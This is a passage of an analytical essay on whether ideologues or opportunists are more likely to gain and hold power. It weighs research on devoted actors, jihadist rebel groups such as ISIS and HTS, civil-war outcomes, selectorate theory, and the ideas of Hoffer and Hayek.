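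Russia is the most disputed case. Maslovskii, in *Сравнительно-исторический анализ «постимперских демократий»*, a Russian review of the book, doubts that the country meets Hanson's definition, because the Soviet Union was never formally an empire and the fairness of Russian elections in the 1990s is questionable. He also thinks Hanson neglects the social groups that might have supported an ideology and underestimates how much communism had shaped Russians' political attitudes. Hale, in *Why Not Parties in Russia?*, instead attributes the parties' weakness to regional political machines and large business groups, which took over the role that parties play elsewhere and crowded them out. If Hale is right, a clearer ideology might not have saved the parties.

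### People who stay when they expect to lose

Some people fight on even when they think they are losing, so optimism about the movement's future can't explain everyone who stays. In the model, this can happen if a creed changes the payoffs. Suppose shame at letting the cause down reduces the temptation payoff from 5 to 4. The threshold falls to (4 − 3) ÷ (4 − 1), or about 0.33, and the pessimist with a weight of 0.36 now stays. If shame reduces the temptation payoff below 3, he will stay however little he cares about next month.

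The anthropologist Scott Atran, the psychologists Jeremy Ginges and Ángel Gómez, and their colleagues have for years studied people like this, whom they call devoted actors. A devoted actor holds a sacred value that he won't trade for material benefits, and is "fused" with a group, meaning he feels no boundary between himself and it. To measure fusion, the researchers show people pictures of a small circle, "me", and a large one, the group, with varying overlap. People count as fused if they choose the picture with "me" wholly inside the group.

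*The devoted actor's will to fight* (Gómez and Atran, 2017) reports interviews with 56 men who had fought the Islamic State (ISIS) around the Iraqi village of Kudilah: 19 Kurdish Peshmerga, 17 Kurds in the Iraqi army and 20 Sunni Arab militiamen. The interviewers asked each man which of five things he would do for his sacred values: die, let his family suffer, kill civilians, carry out a suicide attack, or torture women and children. His score was the number he accepted. The Peshmerga averaged 2.6, the army Kurds 1.8 and the militiamen 1.7.

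The interviewers then made the men choose between their values and their groups. 86% chose a value over a group at least once, and 59% did so when the group was their own family. Those who put a value above family scored higher on willingness to make sacrifices for it, and the reported statistics imply that this choice accounts for roughly 19% of the variation in scores. When 545 people in Spain faced a similar choice online, more than three-quarters chose their family. The minority who chose the value were again more willing to make sacrifices for it, but the choice explained only about 4% of the variation.

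Fighters also rated their own side and ISIS on physical strength and on "spiritual formidability", which they took to mean inner conviction, religious or otherwise. For each rating, they used a slider to make a drawn body larger and more muscular. A man who rated his side's spiritual advantage one standard deviation higher was about 0.4 standard deviations more willing to make sacrifices. His rating of its physical advantage made no reliable difference.

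These results show that conviction and stated willingness to make sacrifices go together among men already at the front. The study had no deserters for comparison, so it can't show that conviction had kept anyone there. The wounded, slightly more than half of the men, expressed more willingness, which Gómez and Atran take as a sign that the answers match behaviour. But wounds also depend on luck and on where a man is posted, and being wounded may itself have hardened him. The scale also counts readiness to torture children as a sacrifice, alongside readiness to die, so a high score could reflect cruelty towards the enemy as well as devotion.

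A rival who tries to break up a devoted movement with bribes may strengthen it instead. *What Sustains Wars* (Atran, 2025) describes surveys of more than 5,000 Palestinians and Israelis between 2004 and 2013. Some people considered a hypothetical peace deal that gave up something they held sacred, such as the Palestinian refugees' right of return. Others considered the same deal with a large payment added, in one version $10 billion a year for a century. The payment increased disgust and support for violence. A symbolic concession, such as an Israeli apology for Palestinian suffering in 1948, made hardliners more willing to consider a deal. Stubbornness over sacred values can also hurt a movement, by making its members reject a bargain that would have served them well.

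Brain scans offer some indirect support. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* reports a study in Barcelona of supporters of a radical Islamist group. When participants said how willing they were to fight and die for sacred values, brain regions that earlier research had linked to weighing the downsides of a choice were less active than when they answered about other values. But the participants were still somewhat flexible. When those who were sensitive to their peers' opinions learned that the peers disagreed with them, one of those regions became active.

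### Creed or comradeship?

Conviction may matter less than the bonds between people who fight together. *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice* (Martel, Buhrmester and colleagues, 2021) compared three possible sources of self-sacrifice: sacred values, moral convictions and identity fusion, which is a feeling of oneness with a group. Its six studies covered gun rights and abortion rights, with about 1,270 people in the United States and Spain. Each of the three usually predicted willingness to fight and die when tested alone, but fusion was consistently the strongest predictor when all three were tested together. According to devoted-actor theory, sacred values should multiply the effect of fusion, but they didn't in any of the studies, and they added a clear effect in only one.

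This is a problem for the theory, but a smaller one for the idea that conviction motivates people, because Martel and colleagues measured fusion with a cause ("I am one with my position on gun control"), not with a group of comrades. They also suggest that sacred values might matter more in a conflict between groups, which their surveys didn't emphasise. Americans' answers to online questions about gun control are weak evidence of how soldiers behave under fire.

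Evidence that comradeship matters comes from the Libyan civil war of 2011. Militiamen's fusion with their battalion was associated with whether they had volunteered for the front line or for logistical support, although the researchers did not measure the men's values. Shared hardship can create such bonds without a creed. *The evolution of extreme cooperation via shared dysphoric experiences* reports that sharing painful experiences produced fusion in groups as varied as military veterans, football fans and martial arts practitioners. An opportunist whose men have suffered together could therefore command their devotion.

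Prisons allow a rough comparison between groups with a creed and groups without one. *Willingness to sacrifice among convicted Islamist terrorists versus violent gang members* reports that jihadists in Spanish prisons were more willing to make sacrifices for their religion than gang members and other criminals were for their most cherished values. Only the jihadists were willing to sacrifice more for their religion than for their group. Prisoners also recalled how attached they had felt when they were sentenced, almost five years earlier on average. Atran writes that, by these recollections, gang members' attachment to their group and its values had faded, while the jihadists' had lasted. That fits the idea that a creed keeps people loyal after material rewards stop, though people who join jihadist cells may have differed from gang recruits from the start.

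### From willingness to victory

None of these studies measured whether devoted groups win. In *For Cause and Comrade*, Atran, Sheikh and Gómez (2014) only "surmise" that devotion lets weak groups persist and often triumph over stronger ones. Atran has since pointed out that, since the Second World War, insurgents willing to sacrifice for a cause have beaten armies and police with four to ten times their resources. But because this compares insurgents with states, it doesn't show whether devoted insurgents do better than less devoted ones.

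Many devoted fighters lost. Atran's own examples of the will to fight include the Jewish rebels at Masada, the defenders of the Alamo and the bodyguards who died with President Salvador Allende of Chile. At Kudilah, about 90 ISIS fighters held off several hundred opponents in what many veterans called the fiercest battle of their lives, and more than half of the 90 died. ISIS lost Mosul, its largest city, the following year. Conviction can make a group harder to defeat, but against a strong enough enemy it may only prolong the war and increase the deaths.

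Shared conviction might also make a group's opponents less willing to fight. In two of Gómez and Atran's online studies, with 964 people in all, Spaniards who saw ISIS as spiritually strong were the least willing to make sacrifices for democracy or to support armed intervention. A movement with a reputation for fanaticism could therefore gain ground because people are reluctant to confront it. The participants were civilians in Spain, though, and the Kurdish fighters who rated ISIS as spiritually strong kept fighting it.

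Devotion also exists outside authoritarian movements. In a 2025 survey of 613 Taiwanese who would be directly involved if Taiwan were invaded, such as reservists and first responders, Atran's group classed 49% as devoted actors, with democracy as their sacred value. In Gaza, after 15 months of war, about a fifth were devoted actors, with Islamic law as their sacred value. In a large Spanish sample, only 12% were devoted to democracy, and only after the researchers reminded them of terrorism.

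### Does the leader have to believe?

All of this evidence is about followers. Atran acknowledges that the theory does not try to model leaders' decisions. If followers' belief holds a movement together, an opportunist who can fake conviction should get the same loyalty while remaining free to change course. He may not even need to invent a creed, because he can draw on a devotion people already have, whether or not he shares it. When Germany invaded in 1941, Stalin appealed to the love millions of people already felt for the motherland more than to communism, and he stopped the campaign to eliminate the Orthodox Church. Once the war had turned in his favour, he put communist ideals back among its main aims.

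Hanson's partial answer is that the founders of ideological movements must be principled. They give up friends and options when nobody else has joined and success is very unlikely, which a calculating person wouldn't do. We can infer little from this about people who join later. Hanson himself expects some converts to join because they calculate that early members will do well if the movement wins. An opportunist could be one of them, and later lead a party that believers had built.

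One of Hanson's cases suggests that a party's founder may not need much conviction. Hanson counts Vladimir Zhirinovskii's Liberal Democratic Party of Russia as an ideological success because it had a clear nationalist programme, yet Zhirinovskii combined radical speeches with faithful support for the Kremlin in every important parliamentary vote. That looks at least as much like opportunism as belief, and his party still outlasted its pragmatic rivals. But Hanson also argues that Russian party leaders' public compromises with the state undermined their activists' commitment, and that this is part of why no party could challenge Putin. If so, a party whose leader's conviction was doubtful could survive but not win power.

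Interviews in Iraq and elsewhere also suggest that followers watch for betrayal. Atran's research was not originally designed to study trust, but fighters kept raising it, and one ISIS member said he would stop trusting the holy warriors if they compromised on Islamic law. Later studies of nearly 12,000 people in several countries fit a pattern in which people who feel fused with a group or value tend to believe in its spiritual strength, that belief goes with trust, and trust goes with willingness to make sacrifices. Because the trust could be in a leader, a group or a value, these studies do not isolate the effect of doubting a leader's sincerity.

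These studies also didn't test whether followers can tell a leader who believes from one who is pretending. In laboratory experiments, people judging whether a stranger is lying usually do only slightly better than chance. Followers have an advantage because they can watch a leader for years and see what he gives up. Even so, a pretender may go undetected if he never compromises in public, though he then has to forgo many of the deals that made pretending attractive.

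People can also detect a group's hypocrisy too late to prevent its rule. In camps for displaced people after the fall of Mosul, Atran's group found that most Sunni Arabs had at first welcomed ISIS as a revolution but had gradually come to see its rule as brutal, corrupt and hypocritical. They still held its ideals of Islamic law and a caliphate, and Atran thinks ISIS survives partly because it can still recruit such people.

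## Do extremist groups win civil wars more often?

Al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, Jabhat al-Nusra, had no real presence in Syria before civil war broke out in 2011. Two years later it was the dominant militant group fighting President Bashar al-Assad. The political scientist Barbara Walter asked in *Friday Puzzler* why extremists so often overtake moderate rebels, and offered an answer in *The Extremist's Advantage in Civil Wars* (2017). Her main examples are Salafi jihadists such as al-Nusra and ISIS, who want to use force to set up a caliphate under a strict reading of Islamic law. Most Muslims do not want this. In a survey of 38,000 Muslims in 39 countries that Walter cites, most favoured democracy and clear majorities rejected violence in the name of Islam.

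Walter calls a group extreme if its aims are far from majority opinion in the population it hopes to govern. By this definition, an extremist leader may be an ideologue or an opportunist.

### How a strict creed could help rebels

The first benefit is cheap recruitment. Rebels face the free-rider problem, and many deal with it by offering wages, protection or loot. A religious group can also promise paradise and threaten damnation or excommunication, and a deserter who believes in the punishment can't expect to escape it by changing sides. These promises and threats cost the group nothing, so it can spend the money it saves on the war.

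A strict creed may also keep out unreliable recruits. A commander cannot tell which volunteers will run away or sell information, and testing them in a training camp is expensive. Salafi jihadists shifted the burden to recruits by requiring them to renounce friends and relatives who rejected the creed. Al-Nusra sent newcomers straight to the front line to test their courage and loyalty. These demands are likely to deter people who only want pay or adventure.

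Finally, civilians who have lived under a corrupt government expect rebels to steal too once they win. Walter argues that these civilians find a leader more believable if he has visibly made a sacrifice, as Osama bin Laden did when he gave up his fortune to fight. Religious groups can also offer courts, as well as clerics who may restrain a leader. If a leader betrays the cause, the true believers in his ranks may punish him.

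Believers join first and fight hard. Once the group wins battles, practical people join too because they want to be on the winning side. Many fighters left the Free Syrian Army, a loose alliance of mostly secular nationalist rebels, for ISIS because they thought it was better funded and organised.

Walter expects extremism to help groups most in civil wars where many groups compete for the same supporters, leaders and recruits know little about one another, and weak institutions leave rulers free to be corrupt. By her count, Syria had four major Sunni factions; Iraq, Libya and Somalia had three each; and Yemen had two. Shia factions in Iraq and Syria were fewer, had local roots, and did not become as extreme. That fits her argument, but Iran also backed many of them, so competition was not the only difference.

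### Supporters and leaders who do not share the creed

A moderate citizen can back an extremist group he disagrees with because he thinks it is more likely to win than its rivals, or less likely to rob him afterwards. Walter therefore doubts that the growth of jihadist groups means more people hold jihadist beliefs, and points out that 99% of Muslims surveyed in Lebanon had an unfavourable opinion of ISIS. But the war was in Syria, and she found no comparable polling from there.

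Leaders of extremist groups don't have to believe in their group's ideology. ISIS's early leaders included religious zealots, disgruntled tribesmen and former members of Saddam Hussein's secular regime. ISIS enforced its rules unevenly and often relaxed them when its popularity fell. In a 2014 video, its leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, called for holy war while wearing what Walter identifies as a Rolex. She argues that ambitious leaders have strong reasons to adopt an extreme creed even if they don't believe it. So even if extremist groups did win more often, that would not show that sincere leaders do.

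Her argument contains a tension, because a strict creed can only prove a leader's sincerity if opportunists find it too costly to copy. Suppose a reputation for sincerity raises a leader's chance of taking the state by *d*, and the state is worth *S* to him. Living by the creed costs a believer *b* and an opportunist a larger amount, *o*. Only believers will adopt it if

*b ≤ d × S < o*

With illustrative values of *S* = 100, *b* = 2 and *o* = 8, a reputation that adds five percentage points to a leader's chances is worth 5 to him, so a believer adopts the creed and an opportunist doesn't. If it adds ten points, it is worth 10 and both adopt the creed, so followers can't learn anything about a leader from his strictness. The more an extreme creed helps leaders win, the more opportunists it should attract and the less it should reassure followers.

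Fear of punishment by true believers could lead even an opportunist to keep his promises. But the threat works only while his followers can remove him, so people who trusted him because of it lose their protection if he gains absolute power.

### Growth in numbers

In *Why Moderates Support Extreme Groups*, Walter counts only a handful of active Salafi jihadist groups before 1990 and 49 by 2013. According to her journal article, by 2016 they made up about 70% of the major militant groups in Syria, half in Somalia and 35% in Iraq.

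These are counts of groups, not of fighters, territory or victories. When a movement splits, the count goes up even if nobody new has joined. Al-Nusra and ISIS came out of the same organisation, and Walter notes that the most extreme groups all broke away from existing movements. She adds in a footnote that observers considered Ahrar al-Sham, a less extreme Islamist group, stronger than either al-Nusra or ISIS in size, military sophistication and political influence.

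Krcmaric (2018), in *Article Review 95*, objects that Walter never defines "advantage". She seems to mean better recruits and more money, and he finds her convincing on both. But he thinks she gives too little attention to the drawbacks of extremism, such as the American drone strikes that devastated the leadership of ISIS and al-Qaeda because they were jihadists. Walter does list such strikes among the drawbacks, along with splits, revenge by zealots against leaders who compromise, and greater difficulty in negotiating peace, but she doesn't estimate whether the benefits are larger. She proposes tests of the theory but leaves them to later research, and she accepts that Gulf money, al-Qaeda's existing network and brutality may explain some of the jihadists' growth.

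Competition might not always favour extreme groups. Tokdemir, Sedashov and colleagues, in *Rebel Rivalry and the Strategic Nature of Rebel Group Ideology and Demands*, argue that it pushes rebel groups to set themselves apart from their rivals. A new group may do that by being stricter if most of its rivals are moderate, but it may do better by moving towards the centre if several jihadist groups already exist. Walter agrees that a fifth jihadist group would gain less than the first.

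### Recruitment, loyalty and survival

Some of the best evidence on individual fighters comes from Colombia. In *True Believers, Deserters, and Traitors*, Oppenheim, Steele and colleagues (2015) used a 2008 survey of former combatants, 582 of whom had first joined left-wing guerrillas. Of these, 506 had left the war individually through a government programme, 27 had switched to the right-wing paramilitaries, and the army had captured 49. The researchers treated the captured fighters as representative of those who stayed with the guerrillas.

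About 14% of the 582 gave ideology as their main reason for joining, 17% gave economic need, and most gave some other reason. Oppenheim and colleagues also cite earlier research in which the best predictor of the side a Colombian joined was which armed group operated in his community. These findings cast some doubt on the idea that a creed is mainly a recruiting tool, at least in Colombia.

Ideology seems to have mattered more for loyalty. Fighters who joined for ideological reasons were nearly 85% less likely than others to switch sides, while those who joined out of economic need were 3.8 times as likely as others to do so. These estimates are imprecise because they depend on only 27 people. Neither motive reliably predicted whether fighters left the war through the government's programme.

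Guerrillas who joined out of economic need were less likely to leave if they had received political training. A group can therefore turn some recruits into believers, which would help an opportunist leader as much as an ideologue. Ideological recruits were more likely to leave if their unit robbed peasants, while economic recruits were more likely to stay. This makes sense, but the evidence is very thin. Only 6.5% of fighters reported such robbery, so if robbery and motive were unrelated, about five of the 582 fighters would have been ideological recruits in units that robbed peasants. The estimated effect on leaving through the government programme is more than 40,000-fold, probably because there were so few cases.

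Loyalty inside a group can go along with hostility to other rebels. Gade, Hafez and Gabbay (2019), in *Fratricide in rebel movements*, collected 508 episodes of fighting between 30 Syrian rebel groups from 2013 to 2015. They scored each group from 1 to 5 on how sectarian it was, how Salafist it was, and how much it wanted to change Syria's borders. The correlation between the average scores of groups that fought each other was −0.62, so opponents tended to come from opposite ends of the scale. Some negative correlation was inevitable, because ISIS was at one end, fought constantly and could not fight itself. But a simulation that kept each group's total amount of infighting the same and ignored ideology produced a correlation of only −0.28.

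ISIS took part in 41% of the episodes and al-Nusra in 15%. Groups further apart in ideology were still more likely to fight each other after Gade and colleagues accounted for the special role of ISIS. Sharing a foreign sponsor made no clear difference. The researchers didn't record who started each fight, so the figures don't show how often extremists were the aggressors. In a separate study of tactical alliances in Syria, Gade and co-authors found that shared ideology was a main driver of cooperation. An extreme group may therefore have few allies, even if its members are loyal.

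Ideological rebels tend to fight longer. In *Ideology and Revolution in Civil Wars*, Balcells and Kalyvas studied 178 civil wars from 1944 to 2016, including 41 in which the main rebels were revolutionary socialists, mostly Marxists of some kind. At any given point, a war with socialist rebels was 43% less likely to end than other civil wars. When they account for foreign support, region and several features of the country, the gap falls to 33% and is less statistically certain. In *Rebels with a Cause*, Basedau, Deitch and Zellman (2022) also found that ideology prolonged conflicts. Secular ideologies did so mainly during the Cold War, and religious ones have become increasingly important since.

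### Victory

Balcells and Kalyvas expected the Marxists' discipline to bring them more victories. They had outcomes for 157 of the wars:

| Outcome | Socialist rebels (40 wars) | Other rebels (117 wars) |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel victory | 10 (25%) | 28 (24%) |
| Draw | 10 (25%) | 29 (25%) |
| Government victory | 20 (50%) | 60 (51%) |

Socialist rebels and other rebels did almost equally well, and a statistical model also found no reliable difference. But with only 40 wars, the margin of error runs from about 14 percentage points below the other rebels' success rate to about 17 points above it, so the data can't rule out a moderate advantage or handicap. Socialist rebels also tended to fight more capable states, so their similar success rate could mean that their ideology helped them just enough to offset stronger opponents.

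Balcells and Kalyvas suggest that the ideology also strengthened those opponents, because a credible threat of revolution gave governments good reason to reform and foreign powers good reason to help them. This would explain how a group can beat rival groups and still lose the war. In Greece, the communist resistance outgrew its non-communist rival during the Second World War, but the communists lost the civil war to the government in 1949. In Eritrea, by contrast, the Marxist EPLF drove out a more moderate rebel group and went on to defeat the Ethiopian army in 1991.

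These rebels were not simply posing as Marxists to get Soviet money. Balcells and Kalyvas looked at 12 groups that received no support from communist powers and found that nearly all had the same disciplined organisation and emphasis on mobilising civilians. They also cite research on the Marxist groups fighting in 1989. Of those still active in 1996, five years after the Soviet Union collapsed, about 55% openly kept their socialist identity. This is better evidence of sincerity than a manifesto, though it concerns organisations and not their leaders.

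### The Islamic State, the Taliban and Hayat Tahrir al-Sham

Three Islamist groups show how far growth, survival and victory can come apart.

ISIS grew fastest, capturing Mosul in June 2014, declaring a caliphate, and soon ruling millions of people in Iraq and Syria. It attracted thousands of foreign recruits, which is consistent with Walter's argument. But its claim to rule all Muslims made alliances difficult, and its attacks and public killings of hostages helped bring in outside powers. It ended up fighting the Iraqi and Syrian governments, Kurdish forces, other Syrian rebels and an American-led coalition. It lost Mosul and its Syrian capital, Raqqa, in 2017, and its last village in March 2019, after which it survived only as an underground insurgency.

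The Taliban took longer and won. They had ruled most of Afghanistan from 1996 until an American-led invasion drove them out in 2001, and they retook Kabul in August 2021. Afghanistan's government was notoriously corrupt, and the Taliban's courts offered many villagers quicker justice, which fits Walter's account. Her other conditions fit less well, because the Taliban had deep local networks and dominated the insurgency, so they had little need to outbid rivals. They also had a refuge in Pakistan, their aims were mostly confined to Afghanistan, and in February 2020 the United States agreed to withdraw its troops.

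The Taliban were flexible enough to negotiate with the Americans, but they kept their programme. After they won, their supreme leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, kept girls out of secondary schools and later banned women from universities. Foreign governments withheld aid and recognition because of the bans, and some senior Taliban opposed them. An opportunist would probably not have chosen that policy unless he feared his most conservative followers more than he valued the aid.

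Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) won after giving up part of its programme. Its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, then known as Abu Mohammad al-Jolani, had founded al-Nusra with help from the Iraqi organisation that became ISIS. In 2013 he refused Baghdadi's demand for a merger and pledged loyalty to al-Qaeda instead. He announced a break with al-Qaeda in 2016 and merged his group with several others to form HTS in early 2017. Walter, writing soon afterwards, thought the new name was partly an attempt to avoid American air strikes.

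HTS came to govern much of Idlib, in north-western Syria. It suppressed rival rebels, including al-Qaeda loyalists, and gradually relaxed its religious policing. In late November 2024 it led an offensive that reached Damascus on 8 December, and Assad fled to Russia. Civil War Paths' *Armed Group Constellations in Multiparty Civil Wars* stresses that HTS needed substantial cooperation from other rebels, including Ahrar al-Sham, which it had previously fought. Assad's allies were also in trouble, because Russia was fighting in Ukraine and Israel had badly weakened the Lebanese militia Hezbollah.

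HTS may have benefited from extremism at one stage and from moderation at another. As al-Nusra, it attracted committed fighters and gained a reputation for discipline. By the time it won, it had dropped some of the commitments that had made enemies of other rebels and foreign governments. Its history shows that a group can recruit under one ideology and take power under a more moderate one. But one case isn't enough to establish that this sequence works in general, and HTS might have lost if Assad's allies had been able to rescue him again.

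### What does Ahmed al-Sharaa believe?

Sharaa became interim president in January 2025, and HTS and other armed groups announced that they would dissolve into the state. In March he signed a temporary constitution that set a five-year transition and made Islamic jurisprudence the main source of legislation. It promised freedom of expression and women's rights to education and work, but also let him appoint a third of the parliament. Electoral colleges chose most of the other members that October, without a popular vote.

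Sharaa's government treated minorities much worse than he had promised. In March 2025 fighters aligned with it killed hundreds of civilians from the Alawite minority, to which Assad belongs, and in July its forces took part in deadly violence in the mainly Druze province of Sweida. Sharaa was much more successful abroad. He met President Trump in May and visited the White House in November, when Syria joined the coalition against ISIS. The United States lifted most of its sanctions that year. In January 2026 his forces took much of the north-east from Kurdish-led fighters, who then agreed to join the national army.

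One reading is that Sharaa is a believer who changed his mind. As a young man he went to Iraq to fight the Americans and spent years in their prisons, which someone who only wanted power would be unlikely to do. He may have concluded that global jihad was ruining Syria and settled for a conservative Islamic government in one country. Leaving al-Qaeda was risky, since some of his followers left to form a rival group that he later had to fight. The change also began more than eight years before he took Damascus, so he didn't invent it for foreign diplomats after his victory.

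Ahmed al-Sharaa can also be read as an opportunist who changed his creed each time he needed to. His oath to al-Qaeda gave him protection when Baghdadi tried to take over his group. He broke with al-Qaeda when the connection was bringing air strikes and putting off potential allies, and his moderation as president helped to end sanctions. He remained in charge throughout, and the temporary constitution gave him great power over the institutions that might have checked him.

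Most of what Sharaa has done since 2024 could be the work of either a conservative believer or an opportunist, because both would want foreign money and control over Syria's armed groups. Under the temporary constitution, the transition lasts until 2030. If he then lost a free election and left office, it would be hard to keep calling him an opportunist. If he refused to leave, his motive would still be uncertain, because a believer who thought his work unfinished might also refuse.

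## What advantages do opportunists have?

An opportunist can change allies and policies easily because he has no creed to betray. Whatever Ahmed al-Sharaa believes, he reached Damascus partly by making changes that a stricter jihadist would have refused. He left al-Qaeda, accepted help from rebels he had once fought, and relaxed his own religious policing. An opportunist may also find it easier to buy supporters and to take over a movement that other people built, and he may have fewer scruples than his rivals.

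### Buying loyalty

The best-known account of how rulers buy support is selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The ruler draws his winning coalition from the selectorate, which is everyone who could have a say in choosing the ruler, such as the members of a ruling party. The theory assumes that leaders want to stay in office and that supporters back whoever offers them more.

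A challenger struggles to compete because nobody can rely on his promises about the future. He needs people's help to take power, but afterwards he can replace them with people he prefers. Suppose the selectorate has 1,000 members and the winning coalition has 50. If nobody knows whom the challenger will keep, a defector has a 5% chance of a lasting place (50 ÷ 1,000). If a current coalition member expects future rewards worth 10 for staying loyal, he can expect only 0.5 from the challenger. The challenger has to make up the other 9.5 in immediate payment.

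This makes loyalty cheap for the ruler. Say the state has 1,200 to spend. A challenger who promised all of it to his 50 supporters could offer them 24 each, or 24.5 including the small chance of a lasting place. The ruler's supporters already expect 10 later, so he can match the offer by paying each of them 14.5 now. That costs 725 and leaves him 475. More generally, if W is the size of the coalition, S the size of the selectorate and F the future reward per member, he can keep

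*W × F × (1 − W ÷ S)*

If the ruler needed 500 supporters instead of 50, the same future rewards would come to 1 each, and a defector would have a 50% chance of a lasting place. The ruler could then keep only 250.

An ideologue who is already in office can spend the surplus of 475 on his programme, where an opportunist might put it in a foreign bank, without giving his supporters any less. A challenger has no such surplus. If an ideologue reserves 200 for his programme, he can offer his supporters only 20 each, while an opportunist can offer 24. In this model, then, conviction puts a man at the greatest disadvantage while he is trying to take power.

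Mobutu's rule in Congo, which he renamed Zaire, shows how far an opportunist can take this. In 1977 a court sentenced his former foreign minister, Nguza Karl-i-Bond, to death for treason. Mobutu spared him, gave him back his old job and then made him prime minister. Nguza fled in 1981 and denounced Mobutu's corruption to the US Congress, but he later came home and served as Mobutu's ambassador in Washington. Neither man let principle stop him from working with the other. Mobutu's fall also fits the theory, because a dying ruler can't promise future rewards. By late 1996 he had cancer and his unpaid soldiers were looting, and few of them fought hard when rebels backed by Rwanda and other neighbours marched on the capital.

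The 5% figure holds only if nobody knows whom the challenger will keep, and a creed can make his choices more predictable. Suppose everyone knows that he will appoint only members of his own sect, to which 100 of the 1,000 belong. Each of those 100 then has a 50% chance of a lasting place, which raises the value of the future reward from 0.5 to 5. For the other 900, it is worth nothing. The ideologue can therefore recruit fellow believers for less but must pay everyone else more. This helps him if the sect includes the officers who guard the capital, but hurts him if he has to win over the ruler's present supporters.

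In Atran's surveys, offering people money to compromise on their sacred values made them angrier, so an opportunist can't simply outbid a believer for the loyalty of devoted followers. An opportunist should do best among officials and officers who already serve for pay.

### Changing sides

An ideology can turn possible allies into enemies, which Althaus and co-authors count among the main handicaps of fanaticism. Communists have denounced religion as superstition, religious fundamentalists have condemned communism as godless, and nationalists of different countries fight one another. All of them tend to regard moderates as weak or corrupt. An opportunist can work with any of these groups, though fanatics sometimes cooperate with ideological enemies too. Hitler and Stalin did so for almost two years before Hitler broke their pact.

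Dogmatism can also make people misread evidence. Althaus and co-authors point to Mao's Great Leap Forward, an ideologically driven economic campaign that led to one of the deadliest famines in history. They also say ISIS wasted resources on Dabiq, a Syrian town of little military value where a prophecy placed the final battle. But ISIS gave up the town in 2016 after fairly light resistance, so the prophecy may have influenced its propaganda more than its tactics. Althaus and co-authors also think Nazi Germany's nuclear programme failed partly because the Nazis rejected "Jewish physics". That is doubtful, since Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues on the project used quantum mechanics and relativity freely. The flight of Jewish scientists, which the paper also mentions, is better evidence that Nazi ideology did damage.

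Opportunists have the advantage of not being bound by dogma, but fanatics can partly offset this by keeping dogma out of the subjects on which their power depends. Hitler, Stalin and Mao were all very good at political manoeuvring and propaganda. Soviet scientists built nuclear weapons and German engineers built the V-2 rocket under regimes that were dogmatic about much else. A closed regime can also steal technology that it can't invent.

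Most of these errors happened after the leader had won. The famine killed tens of millions of people, but Mao ruled until he died. Such mistakes are better evidence of how a fanatical state competes with other states than of who takes power inside one. The trouble with allies is more relevant, because a leader has to deal with it while seeking power. Even so, Althaus and co-authors think fanatics are more likely to attempt coups and revolutions, and possibly better at them, because they are dedicated, united and ready to use terror. They observe that most fanatics who came to rule did so by violence, but this doesn't show how many fanatics tried violence and failed.

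Psychologists have also studied whether adaptable people, whom they call high self-monitors, rise to leadership. These people watch how others react to them and adjust how they present themselves. *Do chameleons lead better* (Lei, 2023) cites several studies in which they were more likely to emerge as leaders and others that found no significant link. But self-monitoring concerns how people present themselves, not their ultimate goals, so an ideologue such as Lee Kuan Yew might also have scored high on it.

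Changing sides too often can also limit a career. Joseph Fouché survived the Terror in France and later served Napoleon as minister of police. Nearly everyone found him useful, but he had no following of his own. After Napoleon's defeat at Waterloo in 1815, he headed a provisional government for about two weeks, the nearest he came to ruling France, and used the position to help bring back the king. The king kept him as a minister for a few months, and Fouché died in exile.

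### Taking over what believers built

An opportunist can take over a following that someone else built. In *The True Believer* (1951), the American writer Eric Hoffer described how a movement passes from thinkers to fanatics and then to practical men. Farnam Street's *Eric Hoffer and the Creation of Fanatical Mass Movements* quotes him at length on this sequence.

Hoffer's "men of words" are writers and scholars who discredit the existing order. They usually have a personal grievance, and Hoffer thinks societies that give intellectuals high status seldom produce mass movements. He quotes the Czech historian Palacký, who said that Czech nationalism would never have existed if the ceiling had fallen in on him and a few friends at dinner. But men of words enjoy argument, can live without certainty and believe in individual judgement, so they lose control once the movement attracts people who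 want to submit to a cause.

Fanatics turn discontent into a movement. Without them, Hoffer argues, it would produce only aimless disorders that the authorities could easily put down, or a change of government that replaced one set of practical men with another. He names Hitler, Robespierre and Lenin as examples of fanatics. But fanatics are bad at running what they have created, because their certainty leads them into blunders.

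Hoffer's "practical man of action" then takes over. He knows that enthusiasm fades, so he relies on drill and coercion. But he has seen what faith achieved, so he keeps up its appearance by using the movement's slogans, honouring its symbols and treating its dead founders as saints. Hoffer observes that the generals, industrialists and landowners who come to look like pillars of patriotism in nationalist movements joined only once success was in sight.

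The opportunist's advantage in Hoffer's account is that believers accept prison and poverty while the movement is weak, and he inherits their organisation when it is strong. France after 1789 fits this sequence quite well, with Robespierre as the fanatic and Napoleon as the practical man. Cromwell and Khomeini don't fit, since each led the believers and then ruled until he died. Hitler doesn't fit either, since no practical man replaced him before Germany's defeat. Farnam Street concedes that Hoffer's categories overlap and that he may have fitted some of his account to the cases after the fact. Hoffer gathered examples from many centuries but did not count the movements that took a different course.

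Hoffer's practical man isn't necessarily an opportunist. He switches from persuasion to force, which a sincere believer might also do to make the movement last. An actual opportunist who joins early takes the same risks as the believers, while one who joins late competes with many other latecomers and with veterans who question why he didn't join sooner.

Opportunists who join a movement late may have to settle for running it from behind a leader who believes in its cause. Haji Bakr, a former colonel in Saddam Hussein's secular regime, planned much of ISIS's takeover of northern Syria, but Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, who had a doctorate in Quranic studies, became caliph.

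### Doing what others refuse to do

The economist Hayek (1944) argued in *Why the Worst Get on Top*, a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom*, that totalitarian systems tend to promote unscrupulous people. He rejected the idea that Nazism was brutal only because thugs happened to found it, and that decent people could run the same system for good ends. In Hayek's view, a government that tries to direct all of society towards a single goal will eventually have to break ordinary moral rules or fail, so people who are willing to break them will do better.

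His argument begins with followers. To impose one plan on everybody, a leader needs a large group whose members agree with one another, and Hayek gives three reasons to expect a bad one:

- Education makes people's values more varied, so the largest group with similar values will be one with low standards.
- The leader can enlarge this group with gullible people who have no firm views and will accept a simple creed if they hear it often and loudly enough.
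- People agree more easily on hating an enemy than on any positive task.

Hatred also appeals to opportunists. Hayek notes that a shared enemy leaves a leader freer to act than almost any positive programme would, because followers who have united against someone haven't agreed on what to do next.

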